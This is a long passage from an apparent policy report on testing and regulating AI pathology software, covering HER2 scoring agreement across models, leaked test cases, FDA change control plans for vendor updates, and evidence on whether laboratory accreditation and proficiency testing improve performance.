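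This problem is worse when many participants use the same software. Suppose a quarter of them use one tool, a new fault makes it misread a slide, and their pathologists accept the error. A quarter of the answers would then be discordant, and the committee might void the case that exposed the fault. If nearly everyone used that tool and the organiser graded by majority, the wrong answer could become the reference standard. A committee would be more likely to recognise the pattern if it knew which software each participant used. CAP already includes questionnaires about methods and equipment with its genetic tests, and the answers help it work out which platforms perform better.

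CAP has been cautious about grading interpretation. For 2026 it introduced programmes in which pathologists score HER2 and other markers on cases a committee has already reviewed. This separates interpretation from stain quality. Emily Meserve, vice chair of that committee, told the College of American Pathologists (2025) podcast that the programmes are educational and that CAP doesn't grade or monitor the results.

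### Ten HER2 tools on the same slides

The Digital PATH Project, run by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, is probably the closest thing so far to a shared-file proficiency test for commercial pathology AI. In *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models*, McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues applied ten independently developed models to 1,124 images from 733 patients with breast cancer. The models scored HER2 staining from 0 to 3+ without access to the pathologists' scores, and no human reviewed their output.

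| Distinction | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| All four scores (0, 1+, 2+, 3+) | 65% |
| 3+ or lower | 97% |
| 0 or any staining | about 86% |
| 0 and 1+, or 2+ and 3+ | about 80% |

The figures for the last two rows come from Friends of Cancer Research's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging*. The 86% overstates how well the models agree, because most slides had some staining. When one model scored a slide 0, another model agreed only about 65% of the time.

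For years the low scores mattered less, because only patients with high HER2 could receive the targeted drugs. Newer drugs also work at lower levels, so the difference between 0 and 1+ can now affect treatment. Jeff Allen, who heads Friends of Cancer Research, said in Diagnostics World News' *Comparison of AI Digital Pathology Tools Finds Means to Measure Performance* that developers had trained the models before low scores were widely seen as important. The models differed more in how they interpreted the stain than in whether they found the tumour cells.

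Pathologists agreed with one another somewhat more than the models did, but they also varied. *Comparison of digital and computational algorithms*, a poster on four tools, reports only low to moderate agreement among pathologists at the low end of the scale. An organiser that graded only whether a slide was 3+ would have a dependable answer key, but it would be testing a distinction the tools already make well. If it graded all four scores strictly, it might fail a laboratory because its tool differs from the majority, even if the tool had not changed since validation. RCPAQAP reduces this risk by treating a small deviation in a HER2 score as a minor discordance.

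Digital PATH measured agreement, not accuracy, and all its slides came from one hospital in Antwerp, so it can't show how the tools would perform on slides stained by other laboratories. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6% of samples failed quality control, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Digital PATH Project Findings*, and a proficiency testing scheme would have to decide how to score these failures. Counting them as errors would penalise a tool for withholding a result that might be unreliable, but if the scheme ignored them, a tool could improve its score by rejecting difficult slides.

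### Leaked cases and special treatment

Good test cases are expensive to prepare, so organisers have reason to reuse them. But a reused case may end up in an AI tool's training data. A laboratory that fails might send the slide to the manufacturer and ask what went wrong, and the manufacturer might reasonably use it to improve the next version. Developers also gather images from hospital archives, which could contain old test files.

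A few leaked cases can hide a decline completely. Suppose three of the five test slides were in the training data of the tool whose accuracy has fallen to 85%, so it always gets them right. It then fails only if it misreads both of the other slides, and the chance of that is 0.15², or 2.3%. A sound tool has the same chance of failing on five new slides.

Virus testing has a related difficulty. *Report of the fourth conference on next-generation sequencing (NGS)* warns that the World Health Organization's reference viruses are too easy for the software because its databases already contain close matches, so passing could give false assurance. One group made the test harder by heavily altering the viruses' sequences and removing the originals from the database. The organiser of a pathology test can't remove a slide from a model that was trained on it, and would need new cases instead.

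The prostate competition kept its test cases away from developers. More than 1,000 teams submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms. They could see their scores on one set of 393 biopsies, while the organisers scored the same versions on a separate set without revealing the results. High-scoring teams generally did about as well on the hidden set, so repeated attempts don't seem to have inflated their scores much. The organisers could withhold the images because teams sent in their algorithms, whereas a conventional proficiency test sends the images to participants.

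Staff can also spoil a test by treating it as special. A technician who knows that a slide is a test might clean it, rescan it until the focus is perfect, or use the newest scanner. CLIA's rules prohibit such extra care, and CDC's procedure requires everyone involved to sign a statement that they handled the samples routinely, but an organiser can't easily check. Digital files would make it easier to disguise a test. With the hospital's help, the organiser could place an image in the ordinary queue under an invented patient's name, provided someone kept the invented diagnosis out of real medical records and bills. This would test the software and the pathologist as they normally work, but not the stain or scanner.

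The rule against sending test samples elsewhere could be a problem for software that runs on a company's servers. The College of American Pathologists complained in its *Statement to the Clinical Laboratory Improvements Advisory Committee* that laboratories can't test an entire process if part of it happens at another site, and gave cloud computing as an example. It wants laboratories to be allowed to send test samples along the same route as patients' samples. Without that change, a cautious laboratory might leave its cloud-based AI out of the test, even if it uses the tool on every patient.

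### The tool alone or the pathologist using it

Patients receive the pathologist's diagnosis, which is a strong reason to grade the pathologist and the AI tool together. Cytology organisations argued similarly in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* that the federal Pap smear test should include computer-assisted screening and assess laboratories instead of individuals.

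Careful pathologists can mask a tool's decline by correcting its errors. Suppose they correct 80% of the errors and add none of their own. When the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the accuracy of the final diagnosis falls only from 99% to 97%. At 97%, the chance of failing a five-slide test is below 1%, and the organiser would need roughly 240 slides to detect the change. The laboratory might accept 97% even though its missed or wrong diagnoses have tripled. Its pathologists are also correcting three times as many errors, and they may correct fewer when they are busy.

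Grading the tool alone would reveal the decline sooner, and it may be the only sensible option for a prognostic score that nobody can check by eye. It would also fail some laboratories whose patients are in little danger. For example, a tool that flags too many benign slides may score badly on its own, even though pathologists dismiss most of the false alarms within seconds.

In *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence* (Palm, Connolly and colleagues, 2023), three pathologists scored slides unaided and then, after a break meant to let them forget the cases, scored them again with the software's results. A test organiser could copy this on a small scale to learn whether the tool helped, but it would double the pathologists' work, and CLIA's rules don't allow laboratories to read a test sample more times than they would a patient's. It would take less work to save the tool's output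 automatically and collect the signed diagnosis as usual.

*Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI analyser improved agreement between readers. Pathologists who use the same tool may agree partly because they defer to it, so the panel that sets the reference standard should read the cases without the tool.

### What an adapted test would need

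Every copy of a software version should produce the same output from the same file, so an organiser could test the software centrally and each laboratory locally.

In the central test, the organiser would run each software version once on a large, secret set of images from many laboratories and scanners. About 400 slides would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, which no laboratory could detect by testing five slides at a time. The computing seems feasible, since Allen said the tools in Digital PATH evaluated about 1,100 samples "in a matter of days and weeks". Manufacturers would have to supply working copies of their software, and some might refuse unless regulators or customers insisted.

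The local test would use unstained sections, which the laboratory would stain, scan and analyse in its normal way. The organiser would compare the tool's raw scores with those from neighbouring sections that it had processed itself. At 16 sections a year, 300 laboratories would need 4,800, so the tissue would have to come from large specimens on which the tool is known to work. Some details would matter a good deal:

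- Each laboratory should report its software version, cut-off, scanner and stain, so that the organiser can tell a fault in the product from a fault in one laboratory.
- The tool's output should be saved before the pathologist answers, and the organiser should grade the two separately.
- Most cases should be new, but a few unannounced repeats would help to show whether a low score reflects a harder set of slides.
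- Contested cases can stay in the test without a grade, because a laboratory's score can still be compared with the same version's score elsewhere.
- The organiser should decide in advance how to count slides that the tool refuses to analyse.

Another kind of check, run by RCPAQAP, could supplement these tests. Laboratories submit their results for about 100 breast cancers from the previous year, and RCPAQAP checks whether the share positive for each marker is within an expected range. An AI version could compare how often a tool flags cancer at similar hospitals. It would need no extra tissue and would cover fixation and cutting, which tests using posted sections do not. However, a hospital with unusual patients could fall outside the range even if nothing was wrong.

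## What happens when the vendor updates the software

A laboratory's validation study and proficiency test results apply to the version of the AI tool it was using at the time. When the vendor replaces that version, the old results can't show whether the new one is better, worse, or about as accurate but wrong on different slides.

An update can also help most laboratories and harm one. Suppose ten laboratories use the same prostate tool, each examines 200 slides with cancer a year, and the tool's sensitivity is 94% at all ten. After the vendor retrains the model, sensitivity rises to 97% at nine laboratories but falls to 87% at the tenth, which uses an unusual stain.

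| | Sensitivity before | Cancer slides missed a year | Sensitivity after | Cancer slides missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine laboratories | 94% | 12 | 97% | 6 |
| Tenth laboratory | 94% | 12 | 87% | 26 |
| All ten together | 94% | 120 | 96% | 80 |

The vendor could accurately announce that average sensitivity had risen to 96% and that the tool was missing a third fewer cancers, even though at the tenth laboratory it would be missing more than twice as many as before. Pathologists there would probably catch some of these, but the vendor's average would give them no reason to check more carefully.

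### From the vendor's decision to the laboratory's next report

A vendor may retrain a model because it has collected enough new slides or has noticed drift. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on planned updates to AI devices, lists both as examples of triggers. Customers also ask for changes. Albert reports that pathologists in Galveston asked Ibex to extend its prostate tool from needle biopsies to prostate chips, which come in large numbers and are mostly benign, and that Ibex was working on it in late 2025. A simpler update keeps the same model but lowers the cut-off for calling a slide suspicious, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

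The vendor then tests the new version on slides that its developers have not used for training. The FDA recommends comparing it with both the original version and the latest one. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a vendor allowed each new version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points without any of them failing its test.

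Next, the vendor has to work out whether the change needs the FDA's permission. It generally must make a new submission if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or would greatly alter its intended use. Adding prostate chips to a tool authorised for needle biopsies would probably require one. For smaller changes, such as correcting a misspelt menu, the vendor only has to keep records in its own quality system.

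The vendor notifies customers and installs the update, either automatically or with help from hospital staff. Ideally, the laboratory first runs the new version on its own slides and keeps the old one available in case problems appear. If the vendor installs the update overnight without warning, the laboratory may issue its next report using software that nobody there has tested.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

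Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes before a company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and still recommends three parts:

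- A description of modifications lists the planned changes, which should be few and specific. The company should state whether software or people will make each change, whether it will reach every customer or only some sites, and how often to expect updates.
- A modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for reasons the company can't resolve, it must record the failure and not release the change.
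- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others.

According to the more detailed 2024 text, a plan may cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another make of scanner), and some changes in use, such as better support for a patient group on which the company now has more data. The device's intended use must stay the same. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need a new submission. If it departs from the plan without a required submission, the FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop its sale.

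The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical patient monitor that warns of a sudden decline. Under its plan, the maker can release a retrained model without asking the FDA again if the model reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original. But if the retrained model can also predict a decline before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to claim that ability.

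A similar plan for a prostate tool could allow a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms. Many pathologists might welcome this, but a laboratory that relies on the tool mainly to catch tiny tumours might not.

A plan could also allow the update that harmed the tenth laboratory. The FDA asks companies how they will test important subgroups, such as images acquired in different ways, so a company that reported results by stain and scanner might notice the problem. But the update would still pass if the pass mark applied only to the average. The company could also miss the problem because a laboratory with an unusual stain may not resemble any of the test sites.

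The guidance is not binding, and some of the matters most important to laboratories appear only as questions for companies to consider. These include whether users can decline an update, how they will see the version number when they review a result, and whether the company can restore an earlier version.

### Plans for pathology products

On May 4, the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast with a change control plan. The tool uses slide images and a few clinical details to estimate the risk that a breast cancer will spread. It accepts images from one Philips scanner and one Leica scanner. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the plan lets Artera add other FDA-cleared scanners and file formats. Each new scanner must pass the same validation as the Philips one, and the update must not affect scanners already in use. ArteraAI Prostate also has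 a plan for adding scanners.

Even adding a scanner can affect patients. In a study of 50 samples, the breast tool classified 25 as low risk from the Philips images and 26 from the Leica images, so at least one sample's category depended on the scanner. Artera deliberately included borderline samples, so this isn't very surprising. But the categories matter because, in the main validation study, the estimated risk of spread within five years was 0.9% for low-risk patients and 8.7% for high-risk patients.

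PathAI has a broader plan for AISight Dx, but this is a program for viewing slides, not an algorithm that diagnoses them. The plan covers scanners, file formats, displays and web browsers, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for AISight Dx. A new scanner needs a clinical study, but an additional file format needs only an image comparison showing that at least 95% of the compared pixels differ by less than 3 units on a standard colour scale.

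PathAI has already used this plan to add two Roche scanners, according to *PathAI expands AISight Dx primary diagnosis clearance* (2025) in the laboratory trade magazine MLO. A laboratory shouldn't assume that its AI tools will also work with those scanners, since an algorithm may be more sensitive to colour than a pathologist is.

As the FDA describes them, none of these plans lets a company retrain a diagnostic model, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would handle an update like the one in the ten-laboratory example.

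### Locked models and cloud services

A continuously learning model, unlike a locked one, adjusts itself as it analyses new cases. The FDA is willing to consider plans for continuous learning, but notes that they are more complex and suggests that companies limit how far the software can change by itself. ArteraAI Breast and Paige Prostate are both locked.

Continuous learning would make local checks much harder to interpret, because the tool might change slightly within days after a laboratory verified it. If each copy learned from its own hospital's cases, the copies would also diverge, and an outside organiser could no longer test one copy and apply the result to the rest.

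A locked model can still change without the laboratory's knowledge if it runs on the vendor's computers. Laboratories use ArteraAI Breast through a web portal, where they upload images and receive a report. Artera could in principle replace the model on its servers without anyone at the laboratory installing anything. A hospital that runs software on its own computers can usually refuse or postpone an update, unless it has given the vendor remote access.

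The model is also only one part of the software. ArteraAI Breast has a separate program that converts some image files before analysis, and Artera's plan allows for changes to it. A fault in this converter could alter every image it converts, even if the model stayed the same. A useful version number would therefore cover the file converter and the cut-off as well as the model.

### The comparison with a new reagent lot

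Laboratories already recheck their tests when a component changes. When a new lot of a reagent arrives, staff typically run a few known samples with both the old and new lots and switch only if the results agree. They likewise compare a replacement instrument with the old one before relying on it. For stains that detect proteins, CAP recommends revalidation procedures in *Principles of Analytic Validation of Immunohistochemical Assays*.

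This is a good model for software in that staff test the new version before using it on patients and keep the old one until the new one passes. But testing a few samples is much less informative for software than for reagents. A weak reagent tends to affect most samples in the same direction, so even a handful can reveal it. A retrained model may give the same answer as before on nearly every slide but a different one on a rare tumour. If an update changed the answer on 1% of slides, a test of ten slides would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

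A difference between two software versions is also harder to interpret than a difference between two reagent lots. A manufacturer intends a new lot to behave like the old one, so a difference suggests a fault, but a vendor usually retrains a model to make it behave differently. When the two versions disagree about a slide, the laboratory needs a reliable diagnosis to know which is right.

Keeping the old version can also be difficult. A laboratory can't keep using a cloud model after the vendor switches it off, unlike an old bottle of reagent, which can stay in the refrigerator until it expires.

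### What a laboratory should re-check

CLIA's definition of a test system doesn't mention software, so it is unclear when an update creates a new system that the laboratory must verify. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) gives clearer advice. The table combines CAP's teaching case on AI with its *If/Then Statements* (2021), which concern slides that people read on a screen.

| Change | CAP's advice |
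|---|---|
| AI algorithm or model | Revalidate |
| Scanner of a different make or model | Full validation |
| Replacement scanner of the same make and model | Scan the same slides on both and compare the images |
| Upgrade to the viewing software | Compare images, then possibly a function check or partial validation, depending on the upgrade |
| Hospital network | Compare stored images immediately before and after |
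| Operating system, extra memory or a new location for the computer running the AI | No revalidation |

The last row comes from the College of American Pathologists' teaching case and seems reasonable for most tools, although re-running a few stored cases would be an easy precaution. The advice on algorithms does not specify how large the revalidation should be. Janowczyk and colleagues complain more generally that recommendations for digital pathology often lack practical detail on how to structure and document validation.

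A small check could easily miss the problem at the tenth laboratory. Suppose staff test the new version on 60 slides, 30 of them with cancer, and reject it if it misses five or more cancers. They would reject a tool with 87% sensitivity about 35% of the time. If they used 100 cancer slides and rejected the tool at 11 or more misses, they would reject it about three times in four. With either test, the chance of wrongly rejecting a tool that still had 94% sensitivity would be below 5%.

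Running both versions on the same recent images would save pathologists much of the reading. If the versions agree on a slide, the update has not changed the result, so pathologists only need to re-read the slides where the versions disagree. They should re-read them without knowing which version gave which answer. They shouldn't rely on the signed diagnosis alone, because the pathologist who made it may have been following the old version's output.

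An update that changes only the cut-off is easier to check. If the laboratory has saved the tool's raw scores, it can apply the new cut-off to past cases and count the extra cancers detected and the extra false alarms without running the software again.

### Contract terms and costs

The laboratory's contract matters a good deal because the FDA leaves much of this to the companies. In its clearance letter for ArteraAI Breast, the FDA notes that its device centre does not evaluate information about contract liability warranties. The agency does recommend that labelling for a device with a change control plan describe the changes made, the data behind them and the tool's current performance. A new version also needs a new unique device identifier if the device has to carry one. A laboratory could ask the vendor to agree to more:

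- The vendor puts the full version number on every result and saves it with the raw score.
- It gives advance notice of any change that could affect results, perhaps 30 days for a routine update, with a shorter period for urgent corrections.
- It supplies test results for each site, scanner and stain, compared with both the previous version and the original, and includes the sites where performance fell.
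- It lets the laboratory test the new version before using it on patients, without charging for the test slides.
- It keeps the old version available for a fixed period and restores it on request.

Restoring an old version isn't always safe. It may have a security flaw that the update fixed, or it may never have been tested with a scanner the laboratory bought later. So the contract should also cover what happens if neither version is acceptable.

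The laboratory pays for local checks unless the contract says otherwise. If a pathologist took two minutes to re-read each of 300 slides, the reading would take ten hours per update, or 40 hours a year with quarterly updates. If the old and new versions gave different results on 5% of the slides and staff re-read only those, the reading would take half an hour per update. Staff would still need time to choose the slides, run the software and write up the results.

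A vendor that paid for all of this would have a reason to avoid unnecessary updates, but might also put off useful ones. If the laboratory paid for everything, it would have a reason to check as little as possible. One fair division would be for the vendor to provide the computing and comparison software, and the laboratory the slides and the pathologist's time.

### Stopping a tool and warning other laboratories

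The laboratory director is usually best placed to stop a failing tool quickly. If the tool is part of a CLIA test system, the director already has to keep unreliable results out of patients' reports. But the hospital's IT department may control the software, and a hospital committee may have chosen it. The hospital should therefore decide in advance that the director can suspend the tool without waiting for either.

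The vendor can withdraw a version from all its customers, and can do so quickly if it runs the software on its own servers. The FDA can act against an unlawful device, but court action is too slow to protect patients tested the following week. An accrediting body can penalise a laboratory, but this doesn't stop other laboratories from using the tool.

Suspending a cancer detector is fairly easy because pathologists can read the slides without it, though they may work more slowly and lose its help with small tumours. Suspending a prognostic tool is harder, because doctors may have to order another test or decide without the score.

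The laboratory also has to review the cases it reported after the update. If it can still run the old version, it can run the stored images through that version and re-read the slides that only the old version flagged. In chemistry, a similar check may be impossible because the old reagent has expired or the sample is gone. The check wouldn't find cancers that both versions missed, but the update didn't cause those misses.

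Other laboratories can easily remain unaware of a problem that one laboratory discovers. CLIA's rules on corrective action concern a laboratory's own results and don't seem to require it to warn other users. The laboratory can complain to the vendor, report the malfunction to the FDA or tell ECRI. But the vendor may have nine other customers whose results have improved, and could reasonably suspect that the tenth laboratory's staining is at fault.

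The update and the stain may both have contributed to the failure. A warning that gave the version, scanner and staining method would help the vendor find other laboratories at risk, while a warning that "version 4 misses cancers" would alarm the nine laboratories that benefited from the update. CAP or another accrediting body could require its laboratories to report such failures. It could also pass the warnings on, which would be useful if the vendor were slow or unwilling to do so.

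### Inspection cycles and the cost of delay

A two-year inspection cycle is much too slow for approving individual updates. A vendor that updated its software every quarter would release eight versions between inspections. If a harmful update arrived at a random point in the cycle, the next inspection would be a year away on average. In that year, the tool at the tenth laboratory would miss 14 more cancer slides than before.

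Inspectors could still check whether the laboratory has a sound process. They could compare the vendor's list of versions with the laboratory's test records, then choose one update and ask for the slides, the results and the director's decision. Between visits, an accrediting body could ask laboratories for a short record of each major update. The body would not need to approve the updates, but it could investigate a laboratory that had accepted eight versions without testing any of them.

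Vendors can reply that repeated local checks delay improvements and corrections. In its clearance announcement, in MLO's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis*, PathAI presents faster software updates as an advantage of its change control plan. Much of that advantage could disappear if every laboratory had to run its own study before installing an update. Vendors would also have to support several versions at once, some with known faults.

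The ten-laboratory example shows that this is a serious objection. The update prevents 54 misses a year across the nine laboratories that benefit, so delaying it by eight weeks would lead to about eight extra misses. A successful check at the tenth laboratory would prevent 14 extra misses a year. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the tenth laboratory would otherwise have taken more than about seven months to notice the problem. If the check took two weeks, that threshold would fall to about two months.

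So vendors have a good case against slow checks, but it weakens if the checks are quick. A laboratory that kept a suitable set of recent slides ready, and could try the new version before its release, might finish in days. The vendor could also release the update to a few varied laboratories first. If the vendor needed to correct a dangerous fault urgently, a laboratory with a cancer detector could switch the tool off while testing the correction, to avoid using the faulty version for longer.

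## Whether accreditation and proficiency testing have improved laboratory performance

CAP offers its accreditation and proficiency testing programmes as a model for AI, which makes sense only if they have improved laboratory performance. Laboratories that fail a proficiency test of a stain and then change their method usually pass the next one. It is much less clear that accreditation itself makes results more accurate, or that laboratories with good test scores make fewer errors on patient samples.

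### Accredited and unaccredited laboratories

Researchers are unlikely to be able to assign accreditation at random, so they compare laboratories that sought it with laboratories that did not. Good laboratories may be more likely to apply, which alone could make accreditation look effective. Even so, some comparisons find no difference. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing* (2026) describes four rounds of testing in Shanghai for a gene variant linked to severe reactions to the gout drug allopurinol. Laboratories did well with or without ISO 15189 accreditation. Experience seemed to matter more. In the first round, all 13 laboratories that had taken part before got the top grade, but only one of four newcomers did. With so few laboratories and errors, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from accreditation.

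*Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* reports that food laboratories testing for mould toxins also performed well with both accredited and unaccredited methods. It suggests that unaccredited laboratories often work to similar standards, sometimes because they hope to apply for accreditation. If medical laboratories do the same, comparisons of accredited and unaccredited laboratories understate how much the standards improve performance.

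Two other results look more favourable but are weak evidence. At a health centre laboratory in Addis Ababa, haematology test scores rose from 84.2% to 100% as staff adopted accreditation standards (*Medical laboratory accreditation in a resource-limited district health centre laboratory*), but the study covered only one laboratory and had no comparison group. *Consensus Guidelines on Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2 (HER2)-Low Testing*, from Malaysia, cites a study in which an accredited central laboratory re-tested breast cancers that unaccredited local laboratories had scored 0 for HER2, and scored 85% of them 1+ or 2+. The central laboratory probably also had more specialised staff, and the comparison assumes that its scores were right.

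### Repeated testing of tissue stains

The evidence for proficiency testing is stronger. Much of it comes from NordiQC, a Danish organiser that sends laboratories unstained tissue sections and grades the stained slides they return. *Proficiency testing in immunohistochemistry* (Vyberg and Nielsen, 2015) reviews more than 30,000 slides from 2003 to 2015. The share of adequate stains for the oestrogen receptor rose from 45% in the first round to about 70–90% in later ones. The share tended to dip when many laboratories joined at once. In the latest round reviewed, 73% of established participants passed, compared with 51% of newcomers.

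Much of this could be general progress. Over the same years, the share of participants using ready-to-use antibodies for this stain rose from 17% to 66%, and the share using fully automated staining machines rose from 6% in 2008 to 59%. Laboratories might have bought these anyway. The established participants may also have been the more committed laboratories, if weaker ones dropped out.

A follow-up of laboratories that had failed gets closer to the effect of the scheme. Between 2003 and 2006, 352 laboratories failed a test for one of six proteins, received specific advice and later took another test for the same protein:

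| After failing | Laboratories | Passed the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their method | 227 | 167 (74%) |
| Did not change it | 125 | 22 (18%) |

The 18% is a rough estimate of how many laboratories would have passed anyway, through luck or an easier test. The laboratories chose whether to change their method, so the better-run ones may have been more likely to do so. This is unlikely to explain the entire gap, so the scheme probably helped the laboratories that acted on its advice. More than a third of those that failed did not change their method, which suggests that a failing grade alone is a fairly weak incentive.

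NordiQC's recent pass rates for HER2 have been high but fairly flat. The latest figure comes from its *Assessment Run B41 2026 HER2 IHC* (2026), and the earliest in this table comes from its *HER2 run B34 2022* (2022).

| Round | Laboratories | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| NordiQC B34, 2022 | 392 | 84% |
| NordiQC B35, 2023 | 403 | 90% |
| NordiQC B37, 2024 | 405 | 89% |
| NordiQC B39, 2025 | 418 | 92% |
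| NordiQC B41, 2026 | 431 | 91% |

The rise after 2022 was a recovery, because pass rates had been slightly above 90% in three rounds before the dip. With about 400 laboratories in each round, changes of two or three points could be due to chance. Tests that laboratories put together themselves improved more, from a 71% pass rate in an earlier 2022 round (NordiQC, 2022) to 85% in 2026. But by then 86% of participants used an approved commercial kit on the machine it was designed for, so manufacturers deserve some of the credit for the overall pass rate.

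The scheme can also detect a fault without identifying its cause. In the 2026 round, ten laboratories failed with one widely used kit even though the same settings usually worked in other laboratories. NordiQC looked for a shared batch or a recurring error and found neither.

### Real patients in Denmark

NordiQC assesses HER2 staining at every Danish pathology department twice a year. In *High inter-laboratory variability in the assessment of HER2-low breast cancer*, Nielsen, Sode and colleagues (2023) compared 14 departments using records of 50,714 women diagnosed from 2007 to 2019. The share of cancers classified as HER2-positive ranged from 11.8% to 17.2%. The share classified as HER2-low, meaning some staining but not enough to count as positive, ranged from 46.3% to 71.8%. If the departments had similar patients, these differences suggest that good results in NordiQC's assessments do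 not guarantee consistent diagnosis.

Differences between patients probably explain little of this, since tumour types and patients' ages varied only modestly across departments. Results also changed over time within individual departments. In one, the share of cancers scored 0 rose from 8.9% to 12.8% to 28.6% in three successive years. Among the eight largest departments, HER2-low rates spread further apart between 2011 and 2019 even though they used the same commercial test.

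Low scores didn't affect treatment in those years, so pathologists had little reason to assign them carefully, and the external scheme concentrated on whether the stain could identify positive cancers. NordiQC grades staining, while the Danish figures also depend on how each pathologist reads the slide. Low scoring therefore drifted substantially under a regime that wasn't really testing it. Testing it directly may help, but that remains difficult. In a German scheme devoted to low scores, 86% of readings were correct and only 71% of 66 institutions passed (*Report of a national external quality assessment program for HER2-low expression*).

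For other tests, proficiency testing results can agree better with routine work. *European follow-up of incorrect biomarker results for colorectal cancer* cites earlier evidence that external assessment reflects laboratories' routine testing for RAS mutations, which guide treatment. It also found that laboratories with recurring errors had lower average scores, so results from repeated assessments can help identify weaker laboratories.

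### China's national schemes

China's recent schemes test how pathologists interpret slides, not how laboratories stain them. The organisers stain the slides themselves and distribute whole-slide images, which is closer to what an AI scheme might look like. *Proficiency testing of diagnosis in histopathology and immunohistochemistry of breast pathology* (2024) reports the 2022 pilot, in which each institution received images of five breast cancers on a USB drive. *Nationwide Pathology Proficiency Testing in China (2025)* (Xue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger online scheme.

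| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 96 with valid results | 657 registered |
| Top-grade hospitals ("Tertiary Grade A") | 95% | 64.8% |
| Subjects | Breast cancer | Seven cancer categories and cytology |
| Typical score out of 100 | Median 89.5 | About 68 (cytology) to 95 (lymphoma) |

In 2022, accuracy was 98% for the oestrogen receptor and 94% for HER2, but only 74% for tumour grade. Nearly half of the institutions misclassified one rarer type of cancer as the common type. General and specialised hospitals scored about the same. Only two institutions failed, but the organisers had fitted a curve to the participants' own scores and set the pass mark at 67 so that a lower score would be very unusual. If every hospital had done worse, the pass mark would have been lower too. This method is reasonable for finding outliers, but it is poor at detecting a decline across all hospitals,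 such as one caused by a fault in widely used software.

Scores in some subjects were higher in 2025, but the cases and participants had changed, so the increase isn't evidence that the scheme improved diagnosis. Lymphoma had the highest scores, but it also had the lowest participation and the largest share of top-grade hospitals. County hospitals, which serve smaller places, entered fewer subjects and were especially likely to skip lymphoma. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary entry probably makes national performance look better than it is. They compare participation, but not scores, by type of hospital, so the study can't show how much worse the smaller hospitals were. In a voluntary scheme for AI, the laboratories least able to check their tools could also be the least likely to join.

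### How the United States came to test Pap smear readers

The Pap smear, in which a reader looks for abnormal cervical cells, is the closest precedent for grading slide interpretation under federal law. Before 1988, federal rules did not cover every laboratory that read these smears or limit how many a person could examine in a day. *Informational Supplement*, a CMS history, attributes the rise of "Pap mills", high-volume laboratories whose errors endangered women's lives, to these gaps. Wall Street Journal articles drew attention to the problem in late 1987, and witnesses at congressional hearings described overworked and unqualified staff (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). Congress passed CLIA in October 1988.

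Cytologists argued that none of the offending laboratories was accredited by CAP or the American Society of Cytology, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). This could mean that accreditation kept standards up, or that bad laboratories avoided it. Both organisations opposed the new law.

The law called for announced and unannounced testing of individuals on site, under normal working conditions as far as practicable. In practice, readers have two hours to examine ten slides without consulting colleagues, and they need 90% to pass. Those who fail take another ten-slide test and, if they fail again, tests of 20 slides. Only Maryland ran an approved programme until 2005, when testing became national.

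*National Cytology Proficiency Testing Update* (Wiseman, 2006) gives preliminary results from that year. Of 12,786 people, 91% passed at the first attempt. The pass rate was 93% for cytotechnologists (who specialise in screening smears), 90% for pathologists who worked with a cytotechnologist, and 67% for pathologists who screened smears alone.

About 90% of the people who took a second test passed it, almost the same as the overall pass rate on the first test. Some may have studied, but one would also expect this if many of the first failures were bad luck. Only 66% of pathologists who screened alone passed the second test, so the test did seem to identify a weaker group, even if it measured individual skill poorly.

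By 2010 the overall pass rate had reached 97%, according to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*, and it has stayed at 97% or 98% since. A change in the mix of readers can't explain the rise, because applying the 2005 pass rates to the 2010 mix still gives about 91%. But weak readers within each group may have stopped taking the test, and the slides also changed. CAP began running an approved test in 2006, using slides on which at least 90% of earlier participants had agreed with the reference diagnosis. *The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing* (2006) found that failures were significantly more common on slides without such checks. The higher pass rate is therefore weak evidence that readers got better.

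CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing for whom when and why* concedes that there is no solid, peer-reviewed evidence that the test improves patient care. It suggests that the test's main benefit may have been to discourage pathologists from screening smears alone. The number of pathologists who did so fell from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, and 84% of the 2025 group passed the test (CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*). But those who stopped may have had other reasons, such as fewer smears or poor pay.

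### Why pathologists objected

Pathologists thought the test was out of date and measured the wrong thing. CAP wanted a test that reflected how most laboratories work, with colleagues discussing difficult smears. A bill that passed the House in 2005 would have suspended testing for a year and then allowed it at most every two years, according to California Healthline's *Bill Seeks Moratorium on Pap Test Proficiency Exams for Providers*. The bill never became law, and CMS still requires the test every year.

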